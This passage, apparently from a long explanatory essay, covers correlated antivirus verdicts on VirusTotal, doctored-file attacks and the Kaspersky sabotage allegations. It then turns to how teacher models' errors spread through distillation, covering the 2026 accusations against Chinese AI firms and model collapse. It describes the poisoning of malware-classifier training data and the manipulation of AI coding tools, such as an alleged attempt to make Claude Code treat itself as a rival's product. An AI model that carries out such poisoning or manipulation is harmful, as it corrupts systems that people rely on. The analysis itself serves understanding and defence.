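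The labels that engines attach to their detections can be better evidence of copying than timing, as the name Bredolab was for Panda's test file. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2023) examined the scanners that VirusTotal runs on web addresses instead of files, using 1.58 billion addresses that at least one scanner had flagged over 30 months. Among the scanners that detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, 27 percent showed a high correlation in what they detected, but only 3 percent did in the type of attack they reported. If vendors were copying whole results, the types should agree about as well as the detections do. However, a vendor can easily copy just the verdict, and some pairs look suspicious. Webroot and alphaMountain.ai, for example, agreed closely on phishing pages, and Webroot always detected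 them first.

*Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what the engines react to by altering thousands of Android apps in controlled ways and collecting 971,000 VirusTotal reports on the altered versions. Replacing an app's digital signature, which identifies its developer, without changing its code reduced detections by about a quarter. The paper attributes much of the drop to engines that recognise blacklisted apps or check signatures. Many verdicts therefore seem to depend on whether the vendor has already encountered that particular app. Copying would produce such verdicts, because a vendor that copies a detection learns the file's hash but nothing about what the file does. A vendor that analyses a file carefully and then blocks it by its hash would produce them too.

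### Ten years of agreement

Zhu and colleagues took all their Windows programs from a single day. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) re-examined changing verdicts on a much larger scale in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. Joyce and colleagues used 25 million earlier VirusTotal reports, from 2006 to 2016, to study how much of the agreement between engines comes from direct links between pairs of them, such as copying, licensing or common ownership.

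Their method gives each engine a weight and estimates the agreement between any two engines by multiplying their weights. It then adds more sets of weights to account for the remainder, stopping when another set would explain less than 0.1 percent. Sixteen sets explained about 61 percent of the agreement on whether files were malicious. For malware family names, the figure was 58 percent. Joyce and colleagues conclude that direct links cannot account for the rest and that more complicated, unidentified causes must play a part.

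This is a useful correction to the idea that engines agree mainly because vendors copy the leaders. Two accurate engines will agree about most files because both are right, and the weights also reflect this agreement, so the 61 percent is not an estimate of copying.

The study's evidence on change over time is easier to interpret, and it shows that a list of related engines can go out of date within months. AegisLab's weight in the main set fell from 0.58 in February 2014 to 0.15, then rose to 0.72 by August. Throughout 2015 its weight was nearly identical to Alibaba's, which may mean that the two shared a source of information. Before 2009 the agreement came from several separate sets of engines, but by 2014 most of it came from a single set that included most of the industry. Joyce and colleagues suggest that vendors had begun to share much more information, partly through VirusTotal.

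### How verdicts become training labels

The relationships between engines also matter to researchers outside the antivirus business who use VirusTotal to build malware classifiers. These programs learn to tell malicious files from harmless ones by training on many labelled examples of both. Labelling a single file by hand can take an analyst hours, so most researchers use threshold labelling, which counts a file as malicious when at least t engines flag it.

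Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned verdicts into labels, 82 used a threshold. In 50 of these, one engine's detection was enough to label a file malware, so a single engine's mistake could mislabel a harmless file. Ten papers relied on engines with a good reputation, but the choice of engines varied between papers. Verdicts keep changing, yet 104 of the 115 papers used only one snapshot of them.

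False labels introduce errors into whatever researchers build from them. If many engines flag harmless programs that use a certain packer, a classifier trained on their verdicts will learn to treat the packer as a sign of malware. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the test files usually get their labels in the same way. The classifier is then marked correct for repeating the engines' mistake, much as copying vendors were in the magazines' static tests. A vendor that built such a classifier into its own engine would add another wrong verdict to VirusTotal.

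The choice of threshold makes a great difference to how stable the labels are. Zhu and colleagues checked how many of their 14,423 files would have changed from harmless to malicious, or back, at some point during the 13 months:

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Files whose label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the figure below 10 percent, so requiring a second engine to flag the file removes most of the instability. But a stable label may still be wrong. If twelve vendors share a false positive and never review it, the file will stay labelled malicious under any threshold up to 12.

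To measure accuracy, the researchers needed files that they knew to be malicious or harmless without relying on any engine's verdict. They used two commercial tools to obfuscate four ransomware programs, scrambling the code to make it hard to read, and checked that all 120 resulting files still worked as ransomware. They obfuscated two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program, in the same way to produce 80 harmless files. Legitimate companies also obfuscate their software, usually to protect it from being copied. The researchers compiled another 156 harmless programs without obfuscation.

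The engines made almost no mistakes on the ordinary harmless programs. About three quarters of them wrongly flagged some of the obfuscated harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 percent of those programs. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, which other researchers had picked as especially trustworthy, were among the engines that flagged most of the malware but also most of the obfuscated harmless programs, apparently because of the obfuscation.

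A threshold between 2 and 15 engines worked well for programs without obfuscation. With the obfuscated harmless files included, at least 95 percent of the files labelled malicious really were malicious only when the threshold was between about 45 and 55 engines, and thresholds that high missed around half the malware. These figures come from only six original programs and two obfuscation tools, so they may not apply to obfuscated software in general. But they show that dozens of engines can be wrong about the same file even if no vendor copies another's verdict.

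Threshold labelling is still common. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) uses a threshold of four and says that this follows most of the literature, although the most common choice in the survey was one. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, treats a file flagged by eight or more engines as far more likely to be malicious than a file flagged by only one or two. This is generally reasonable, but enough products use Bitdefender's engine that one Bitdefender mistake could in principle reach a threshold of eight.

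Waiting before collecting verdicts helps with some errors. *EMBER2024* (2025), which presents a large set of files for training and testing classifiers, ensured that VirusTotal rescanned every apparently harmless file at least 30 days after its first submission. The delay gives vendors time to detect malware they missed at first and to withdraw their own mistakes, but it also gives other vendors time to copy false positives.

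A fixed vote threshold may label the same app differently from one month to the next. *Maat* (2020) compared reports on the same Android apps from two dates and found that almost 85 percent of the apps had at least one changed verdict. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes two malicious apps whose reports lost correct detections because VirusTotal no longer included the scanners that had made them.

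Engines can also all miss the same malware. *MASCOT* (2025) compiled malware from source code and uploaded 1,161 of the resulting programs to VirusTotal. Of these, 9.9 percent had no detections from any engine, even though the programs' own documentation indicated they were malicious. Even a threshold of one detection would label all of these harmless in a training set.

### How much another vote adds

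The reason the engines agree hardly matters to somebody who counts votes, because a mistake that five vendors copied does the same damage as one that five products inherited from a single licensed engine.

Suppose that each of 65 engines wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that five or more flag the same harmless file is then about 1 in 2,000, so a threshold of five looks very safe. Now suppose that six of the engines always give the same verdict, as the engines in the Bitdefender group nearly did. Those six are all wrong on the same 1 percent of harmless files, and each of those files passes the threshold. False labels become about 20 times as common, although no engine has become less accurate.

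Most engines are neither identical nor independent. Statisticians describe the cases in between with the effective number of votes. If n votes each have the variance s², and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent votes would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as reliable as the n correlated ones:

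m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten votes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of votes is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more engines hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At the same correlation, all 65 engines would count as 1.97 votes. If the correlation is 1, any number of engines counts as one vote.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true figure is hard to measure. The formula requires the correlation between the engines' errors, because engines also agree when they correctly detect the same malware, and that agreement is no reason to discount them. Measuring errors requires files that somebody has classified without relying on the engines, and Zhu and colleagues managed to prepare only 356. The correlation must also vary between types of file, since engines that made few mistakes on ordinary harmless programs made many of the same mistakes as each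 other on obfuscated programs.

Counting correlated votes does seem to cause errors in practice. In a 2022 preprint, Choo and colleagues tried to classify malicious web addresses as phishing pages or sources of malware. A majority vote among the scanners was right 81.72 percent of the time, compared with 97.47 percent for a machine learning model that took account of the scanners' correlations and specialities. Not all of this improvement comes from handling correlation, because many scanners label an address only as "malicious", which doesn't help a majority vote choose between the two types.

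### Why a sensible vendor might follow the crowd

Copying can be a reasonable decision for each vendor even when it makes the industry less reliable. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this happens with their theory of informational cascades. In their model, people face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence they had.

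To apply the model to antivirus laboratories, suppose a file is equally likely to be malicious or harmless, and each laboratory's own analysis is right 80 percent of the time. The first laboratory goes by its own analysis. If the second laboratory's analysis agrees, two analyses support the same verdict. The third should then give that verdict whatever its own analysis shows, because a contrary result would cancel only one of the two. Later laboratories therefore can't infer the third's analysis from its verdict, so the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is every laboratory after it.

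If the first two laboratories disagree, their results cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. (This assumes that a laboratory with evenly balanced evidence goes by its own analysis.) The cascade therefore ends up on the wrong side with a probability of

0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.04 / 0.68,

or about 6 percent. Following is clearly sensible for a laboratory that would be wrong 20 percent of the time on its own. But if 21 laboratories had each reported the result of their own analysis, the majority would have been wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time. The followers improve their own verdicts by hiding information that would have been useful to everybody else.

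A cascade can happen without a dominant leader, because it follows whoever happens to decide first. That is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that no single engine influenced all the others, but so are many other explanations.

Real vendors may do worse than the laboratories in the model. Those laboratories know the order of the verdicts and understand that the later ones add no information, so a little new public evidence can reverse the cascade. A VirusTotal report shows the current verdicts but not the order in which they appeared. A vendor that treats twenty detections as twenty independent opinions will be much too confident in them.

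### Counting related engines once

One remedy is to give related engines a single vote. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this when it works out the family name of a piece of malware. The paper lists products known to be connected through ownership, licensing or a sharing agreement, and the tool counts connected products as one vote if they give the same name. It also translates between vendors' different names for the same family.

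ClarAVy then estimates how often each product confuses one family with another, and gives a product's vote more weight on the families it usually gets right. It has no correct labels to check against, so it guesses the true families from the products' answers, uses those guesses to re-estimate each product's errors, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested the tool on two collections of malware whose family names came from sources other than antivirus products, mainly published reports. The table compares it with AVClass, the most accurate earlier tool they could run on both.

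| Method | MOTIF (3,095 files) | MalPedia (9,847 files) |
|---|---|---|
| AVClass, with its update module | 54.1% correct | 44.1% correct |
| ClarAVy, choosing the name with the most votes | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| ClarAVy, with estimated error rates | 64.2% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement from the first row to the second comes from reading the vendors' labels more accurately, and the rest from estimating each product's errors. The comparison does not show how much the rule about related engines contributes. Any such tool is also limited because no product gave the right family for 18.6 percent of the MOTIF files, and only one did for another 11.5 percent.

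ClarAVy also gives each name a confidence score, and names with a score of at least 70 percent were right about 90 percent of the time on MOTIF. But the score depends partly on how much the products agree, so a wrong name that many vendors copied could score high. *AndroTruth* (2025) similarly criticises both tools because, when several engines share a mistake, combining their answers may pass it on instead of correcting it.

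The list of related products can include only publicly known connections, so a vendor that quietly copies its rivals still gets its own vote. For this reason, the tool would probably have labelled Panda's harmless test file as Bredolab, which would easily have won the vote even with each group of related engines counted once.

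## Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

Panda's test file and the files in Kaspersky's 2010 demonstration were useless programs, so flagging them harmed almost nobody. A false positive on a program that people need does much more damage, but is hard to cause just by planting a false verdict. Whoever plants it needs an engine on VirusTotal, and other vendors may keep lists of popular clean programs that stop them from copying the detection.

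A doctored file avoids both problems. The attacker takes a legitimate program, adds something that looks malicious and uploads the altered copy, which anybody can do. The copy has a new hash, so it is not on any vendor's list of clean files. A laboratory that examines the copy may even be right to call it malicious, because some doctored files contain real malicious code.

If a vendor blocks only the altered copy's hash, its customers won't notice, since none of them has that file. But the vendor's software may also write a generic signature to catch variants of the file. Most of the altered copy is still the legitimate program, so if the signature matches some of this shared code, the engine will also flag the original on customers' computers.

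Independent analysis protects vendors less well against doctored files than against planted verdicts. A competent analyst would have found nothing wrong with any of Kaspersky's 20 files. The same analyst would find something suspicious in a doctored file, and could cause a false positive by generalising carelessly from it, without copying another vendor's verdict. Other vendors may then copy the mistake.

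### What the vendors reported

Microsoft published the most detailed account of such an attack. On 7 March 2013 its antivirus software wrongly flagged an installer for a Brother printer, a program from the printer maker Epson and a small utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. On 6 March, someone had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of clean files altered to contain fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware.

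Batchelder later told Reuters that it took him about six hours to find the cause. The printer code closely resembled an altered file that Microsoft had classified as malicious, so the engine quarantined both.

Slides from the same conference, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), describe two waves of files. About 300 altered clean files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. From 29 April, Microsoft received about 2,000 junk files assembled to set off detections, and more were still arriving in October. Most of the files counted in the slides were therefore junk that had never been good programs, whereas Reuters wrote that Microsoft eventually found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad.

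Batchelder and Jia assumed that both waves were reconnaissance. Whoever sent the files seemed to be learning how vendors' automated systems select what to detect and whose verdicts they rely on, perhaps to make a particular vendor flag a particular program later. Batchelder and Jia also searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's engine in this way, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. If the waves were reconnaissance, the trouble with the printers may have been a side effect.

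The files spread beyond Microsoft. Many vendors passed them on and wrote detections for them, and one of Microsoft's partners had a false positive because of a copied signature. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a German testing laboratory. AV-Test's Andreas Marx found that vendors had given them to sample-collection services, which had passed them to testers. Testers check their samples but ultimately trust the vendors that supplied them. An engine that correctly ignored the two files could therefore have lost points, as in the static tests that Kalkuhl had criticised three years earlier.

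Other vendors described similar attacks to Reuters in less detail. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, with separate copies for different language versions. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, the former chief technology officer of AVG, recalled waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, with the last at the beginning of 2013. He said the trouble stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its engine.

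Kaspersky says that it was a victim too. In November 2012 its products wrongly flagged the programs for the gaming platform Steam, the Russian company Mail.ru's game centre and the Chinese company Tencent's chat service QQ. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) explained in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that his company's laboratory had been receiving slightly altered copies of the three programs for several months, through VirusTotal and other exchanges. Each copy contained malicious code, apparently in exactly the place where automated systems would look for it. The laboratory's software classified the copies as malicious and stored them in its database.

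The false positives began only when the developers of the real programs released updates. Kaspersky's software found very similar files in its database and flagged the new versions. Presumably it had recognised the older versions as clean but had never seen the new ones. Several dozen doctored files were enough to cause these false positives. Kaspersky declined to give Reuters copies of the files, so the explanation rests on the company's word, although it would have been hard to invent false positives on such popular programs.

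The attacks may not all have come from the same people. The waves of attacks on AVG began around 2009 and ended at about the time the attacks on Microsoft started. The altered programs also differed, and no vendor has published a comparison of the files. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought fixing the weakness mattered more.

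In October 2013 several leading vendors discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the participants considered two explanations in particular but could not decide between them. The attacker could have been another antivirus vendor, or a powerful malware author learning how to avoid detection. His account shows that people in the industry already thought a vendor might be responsible nearly two years before anyone publicly accused his company.

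### The former employees' allegation

On 14 August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of such attacks. Both asked not to be named and said they were among a small group who knew about the operation. They said Kaspersky had caused false positives in rival products on and off for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. According to them, the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself.

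The former employees said that Kaspersky wanted a larger share of the market and that its founder wanted to punish smaller companies that imitated his software instead of developing their own technology. "Eugene considered this stealing," one of them said. That much is believable, since he has made the same complaint publicly.

They also described how the attacks worked. Kaspersky's researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' products to learn what would make them flag a good file. The researchers then added bad code to an important, widely used program and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rival engines would flag the original as well. Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

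This method does not fit very well with the motive of punishing copycats. A doctored file harms any vendor that generalises from it carelessly, including one that does all its own analysis. Planting false verdicts in Kaspersky's own engine, as the company had done openly for its demonstration, would have been a simpler way to hurt only the companies that copied Kaspersky. Doctored files make more sense as a way to win customers from large competitors, or to reach the small copycats through Microsoft.

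The alleged peak from 2009 to 2013 coincides with AVG's four years of bad samples, and the alleged method is close to what Microsoft found. But Microsoft had presented its findings publicly in 2013, so the former employees could have known about the method without having taken part. They also declined to give a detailed account of any specific attack, which others might have been able to check. Microsoft, AVG and Avast did not comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer attack.

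### The leaked emails

Two weeks later, Reuters' *Kaspersky threatened to 'rub out' rival, email shows* (2015) added written evidence. Reuters had seen several emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky apparently discussed attacking AVG. That July, he accused AVG of poaching his staff, mostly managers, and wrote that he increasingly wanted to "smack them with their falses". "Falses" seems to be slang for false positives.

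On 7 October he urged his team to consider "rubbing them out in the outhouse", a phrase from Vladimir Putin's well-known threat against Chechen rebels. He added that the company's European chief was very positive about "falses". The next day he complained that AVG might soon go public and earn a billion, and wrote that they would definitely use "rubbing out" as one of their methods.

According to the emails, he also claimed that the company had used the trick before, in China in 2002 and 2003, and had dislodged one of the market leaders there. He called the trick a "rubber bomb", after a Russian joke about an explosive that keeps bouncing and doing more damage, and thought the company would not be doing so well in China without it.

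The emails did not name the Chinese company, but a former Kaspersky employee told Reuters that it was Jiangmin, then one of the largest antivirus vendors in the country. Two former Jiangmin engineers and a Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said that Jiangmin copied Kaspersky's detections. The expert said that Kaspersky made threats and tried to negotiate a licence, and that when this failed, it began faking some of its detections in China to cause trouble for Jiangmin's customers. All four spoke anonymously, and Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

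The alleged attack in China used false verdicts rather than doctored files, and it fits the motive of punishing copycats much better. Jiangmin's engine also provides a little independent evidence, because it was one of the many that followed Kaspersky in calling Panda's test file Bredolab, but it did so seven years after the alleged attack.

The plans for AVG may have a more innocent explanation. The German magazine that tested vendors for copying in 2009, with Kaspersky's help, presented its results in October, the month of the most aggressive emails. Threatening to hit AVG with its "falses" could have meant threatening to embarrass it in public. A reader's comment under *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, lends this some support. It contains an unverified quotation from a 2012 Russian forum post, apparently by Eugene Kaspersky,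 about a presentation his company had given to market analysts. According to the post, rivals such as AVG and Avast had gone public or planned to, and investors should know the truth about their business.

Public embarrassment doesn't explain the "rubber bomb" well, though, because he described it as a trick that had worked on a competitor. If the emails are genuine, he probably believed that his company had sabotaged a rival, and he was probably willing to do it again. Reuters itself pointed out that the emails do not confirm that anybody attacked AVG.

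### Kaspersky's denial and other people's doubts

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives in competitors' products, and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". When Reuters asked about the emails, the company answered that they "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters was taking "supposed statements" out of context. It is unclear from this answer whether the company thought the emails were forged or were real but quoted misleadingly.

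Eugene Kaspersky called the first Reuters article a mixture of facts and fiction. He complained that it offered no evidence, and asked whether people really thought that a business built on trust would do such things. His main argument was that his company had suffered from the same attacks. If it did, it is less likely to have been behind them, but that doesn't rule it out. Several groups may have been sending doctored files during those years, so the company could have been attacked by one group while running a campaign of its own.

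Several people outside the company were also sceptical. Liam O'Murchu, a manager at the American antivirus company Symantec, wrote that Symantec had investigated the attacks but had not found out who was responsible. According to SecurityWeek, he added that there had been suspects and that Kaspersky was not one of them. His statement is useful evidence because Symantec was a competitor and had little reason to protect Kaspersky, but he did not name the suspects or explain what had ruled Kaspersky out.

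John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products and organised the Berlin conference, doubted that sabotage would be worth the trouble. He thought an attacker would need to make a very important file look malicious, such as one that Windows needs to run, to create headlines that seriously harmed a vendor's reputation. Large vendors should be testing their updates against such files. The printer attack partly supports him, because Microsoft fixed its mistakes within hours. But it also shows that a large vendor's checks could fail for hundreds of thousands of customers. Hawes also assumes that the attacker weighs the effort against the benefit, while the former employees described a man who wanted revenge.

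Boris Sharov of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity it was not clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anybody. He blamed the vendors that had no proper infrastructure for analysing files. That criticism is reasonable for planted verdicts but less convincing for doctored files, which fooled Microsoft's own automated systems. Sharov also questioned the timing of the accusation, since relations between the United States and Russia were getting worse. The timing could explain why someone came forward in 2015, but it is not evidence that they were lying. Sharov was not a neutral observer, because Dr.Web had also tested its rivals with modified files.

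ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* concluded that there was no proof either way, though its writer's gut feeling was that Kaspersky was innocent.

### What would settle the question

Somebody attacked antivirus vendors with doctored files, and the attacks are well documented. Microsoft described the files in detail in 2013, before anybody had accused Kaspersky, and three other companies reported attacks of their own. Kaspersky's 2010 test is equally well documented, because the company announced it. The test shows that Kaspersky resented copycats and understood how false detections spread, but not that it doctored any files. Kaspersky also gave its test files to journalists, which most saboteurs would not do.

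The link between Kaspersky and the attacks depends on the accounts of anonymous former employees and on emails that no independent expert seems to have authenticated in public. The emails are the better evidence because they contain dates and specific plans. Experts could examine the original messages, including the data added by mail servers, and compare them with copies from the recipients or the company's archives. But even genuine emails would only prove what Eugene Kaspersky wanted in 2009, and other evidence would be needed to show that his staff carried out the plan.

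The printer attack might be easier to resolve, because Batchelder and Jia published the hashes of several of the files. If a former employee produced a disk from Kaspersky's offices that held one of these files, with reliable proof that it was there before anyone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal, that would be very strong evidence against Kaspersky. A later copy would not be evidence, because VirusTotal sends such files to laboratories across the industry. VirusTotal's records may not help much, because the sender used Tor, which hides where a connection comes from.

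Rahul Kashyap of the security company Bromium similarly told SecurityWeek that he doubted anyone could reliably attribute the attacks to Kaspersky unless the informants had carried them out themselves and kept good evidence at the time.

Clearing the company completely would be even harder, because the allegation covers more than ten years and several targets besides Microsoft. If investigators proved that a gang of malware writers had attacked Microsoft, that would clear Kaspersky of only that attack.

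No decisive evidence seems to have become public since the emails of August 2015. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, but the government's stated reason was the risk that the Russian state could exploit the company, which is separate from the sabotage accusation. On the public evidence, it is quite plausible that Kaspersky at least planned to sabotage a rival, but there is no good reason to blame it for the printer attack.

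### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

An attacker can also contaminate the industry's data by starting from real malware instead of a legitimate program. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American nonprofit MITRE, lists one such case as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it within a short time.

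The samples were variants of a single file. Their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable file. Somebody had repeatedly rewritten the original's code with a publicly available tool. This left most of the variants unable to run, but several vendors still assigned them to the ransomware family.

These labels are wrong because the files can't run and so can't encrypt anything, but the mistake is less obvious than detecting a printer installer. The files did come from the ransomware, and a generic signature is supposed to recognise altered versions. Blocking them does no direct harm, since no customer needs a broken piece of ransomware. But anyone who counts the samples will overestimate how active the family is, and a classifier that trains on them will learn from code that never worked.

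MITRE goes further and states that the variants poisoned the data that machine learning models use to identify this family. That may well be true, but the entry does not name a model or report that any model became less accurate. It lists the attacker as unknown and gives no references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the case in the same words and also credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation. Whoever uploaded the files may have wanted to corrupt the vendors' data, or may have been testing how much they could change the ransomware before engines stopped recognising it.

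## How a teacher model's errors reach its students

Training a student model on its teacher's outputs makes it more likely to produce similar outputs, including the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes tend to average out over many examples, but the student learns mistakes that follow a pattern, so it can end up either more or less accurate than its teacher.

### Which mistakes survive

Take again the teacher model that is unsure when VirusTotal opened. It answers 2006 half the time, 2004 (the right year) 40 percent of the time, and some other year otherwise. A developer's script asks the question 1,000 times in slightly different words and saves the answers. If kᵥ of the N saved answers give the year v, the student's training lowers

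− Σᵥ kᵥ log qᵥ,

where qᵥ is the probability that the student gives to the year v. This sum is smallest when qᵥ = kᵥ/N, so a well-trained student ends up with the teacher's own probabilities, about 50 percent for 2006 and 40 percent for 2004. If the developer then makes the student always give its most probable answer, it will answer 2006 every time. The teacher was right 40 percent of the time, and the student never is. If the two figures were the other way round, the teacher would be right half the time and the student always.

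Most questions appear in a training file only once, so random errors have to average out across similar questions. Suppose the teacher adds long numbers and makes a random slip in one sum out of ten. The slips have nothing in common, so the simplest rule that fits most of the file is correct addition, and the student may learn to add better than its teacher. But if the teacher always forgets to carry a digit into the fourth column, the student can learn that rule as easily as the right one. Even random slips may not average out, because a large student that sees a small file many times can memorise each slip.

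Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far students can surpass their teachers. They used small models trained on a task to label examples for larger models that had not been trained on it. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the teachers' average accuracy was 79.2 percent. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average from 75.1 to 82.5 percent. The training method gave some weight to the student's confidence, which probably reduced the effect of bad labels.

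The teachers' mistakes still lowered the students' accuracy, which reached 86.3 percent when the same students trained on correct labels instead. On questions that a teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right only 71.9 percent of the time. Students also gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, which makes sense because a teacher can't correct a mistake it shares with its student. However, this relationship was much weaker once the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

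Students also learn their teachers' style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of one student model on each set of answers. Given a response, a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written it 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

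A teacher's correct answer can become false when a student copies it. For example, ChatGPT is right to give its name as "ChatGPT", but a student that learns to give the same answer is wrong. Soon after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Its training data probably included text from ChatGPT, but DeepSeek could have collected that text without querying ChatGPT, because people had already posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

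### Anthropic's accusation and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had gone through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thought it was after |
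|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of software tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but even 150,000 exchanges is five times as many as Li and colleagues used to give a student a recognisable style. Some of the requests could also pass on errors that are hard to spot. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. A student trained on those grades would learn Claude's misjudgements without seeing a false statement by Claude. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. This reasoning may be plausible but contain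 bad arguments for a correct conclusion, and a developer who checks only the conclusion will not notice them.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new flaw in a popular teacher could therefore reach a competitor's training data within a day.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from network addresses and from request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

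The accused companies had still not responded by 20 July, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. By then Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models in tests, and American officials were accusing the company of distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

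The Chinese government has been more outspoken. On 27 July its commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). If both governments are right, errors are passing from American models to Chinese ones and from Chinese models to American ones.

The most detailed official accusation came in September, when three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint cybersecurity advisory. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. It said distillation was the core of their development strategy and listed the models each had allegedly copied. According to the agencies, Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to make Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, treat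 itself as a MiniMax product.

Some of the advisory's dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first version of either DeepSeek model. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or combined several campaigns into one. Either way, the list is not reliable evidence of which teacher contributed to which student.

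China's foreign ministry called the American claims unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The article adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

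Anthropic reported much larger campaigns the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, according to ThePrint. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is more than nine times the February total for all three companies.

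The accusations in this dispute suggest that competing models that look independent may have learned from the same few teachers. Most of the dispute is about permission, which doesn't affect how errors spread, since a laboratory that distils its own model into a smaller one also passes on errors.

### Students that become teachers

Errors can build up if each student teaches the next one. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. The idea became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* after a first version had circulated since 2023.

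When models learn from other models' outputs, rare things disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 contains a rare word, and that a model has learned this rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences for the next model, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens and the next model learns only from those sentences, the word is permanently lost, along with anything that later models could have learned from it.

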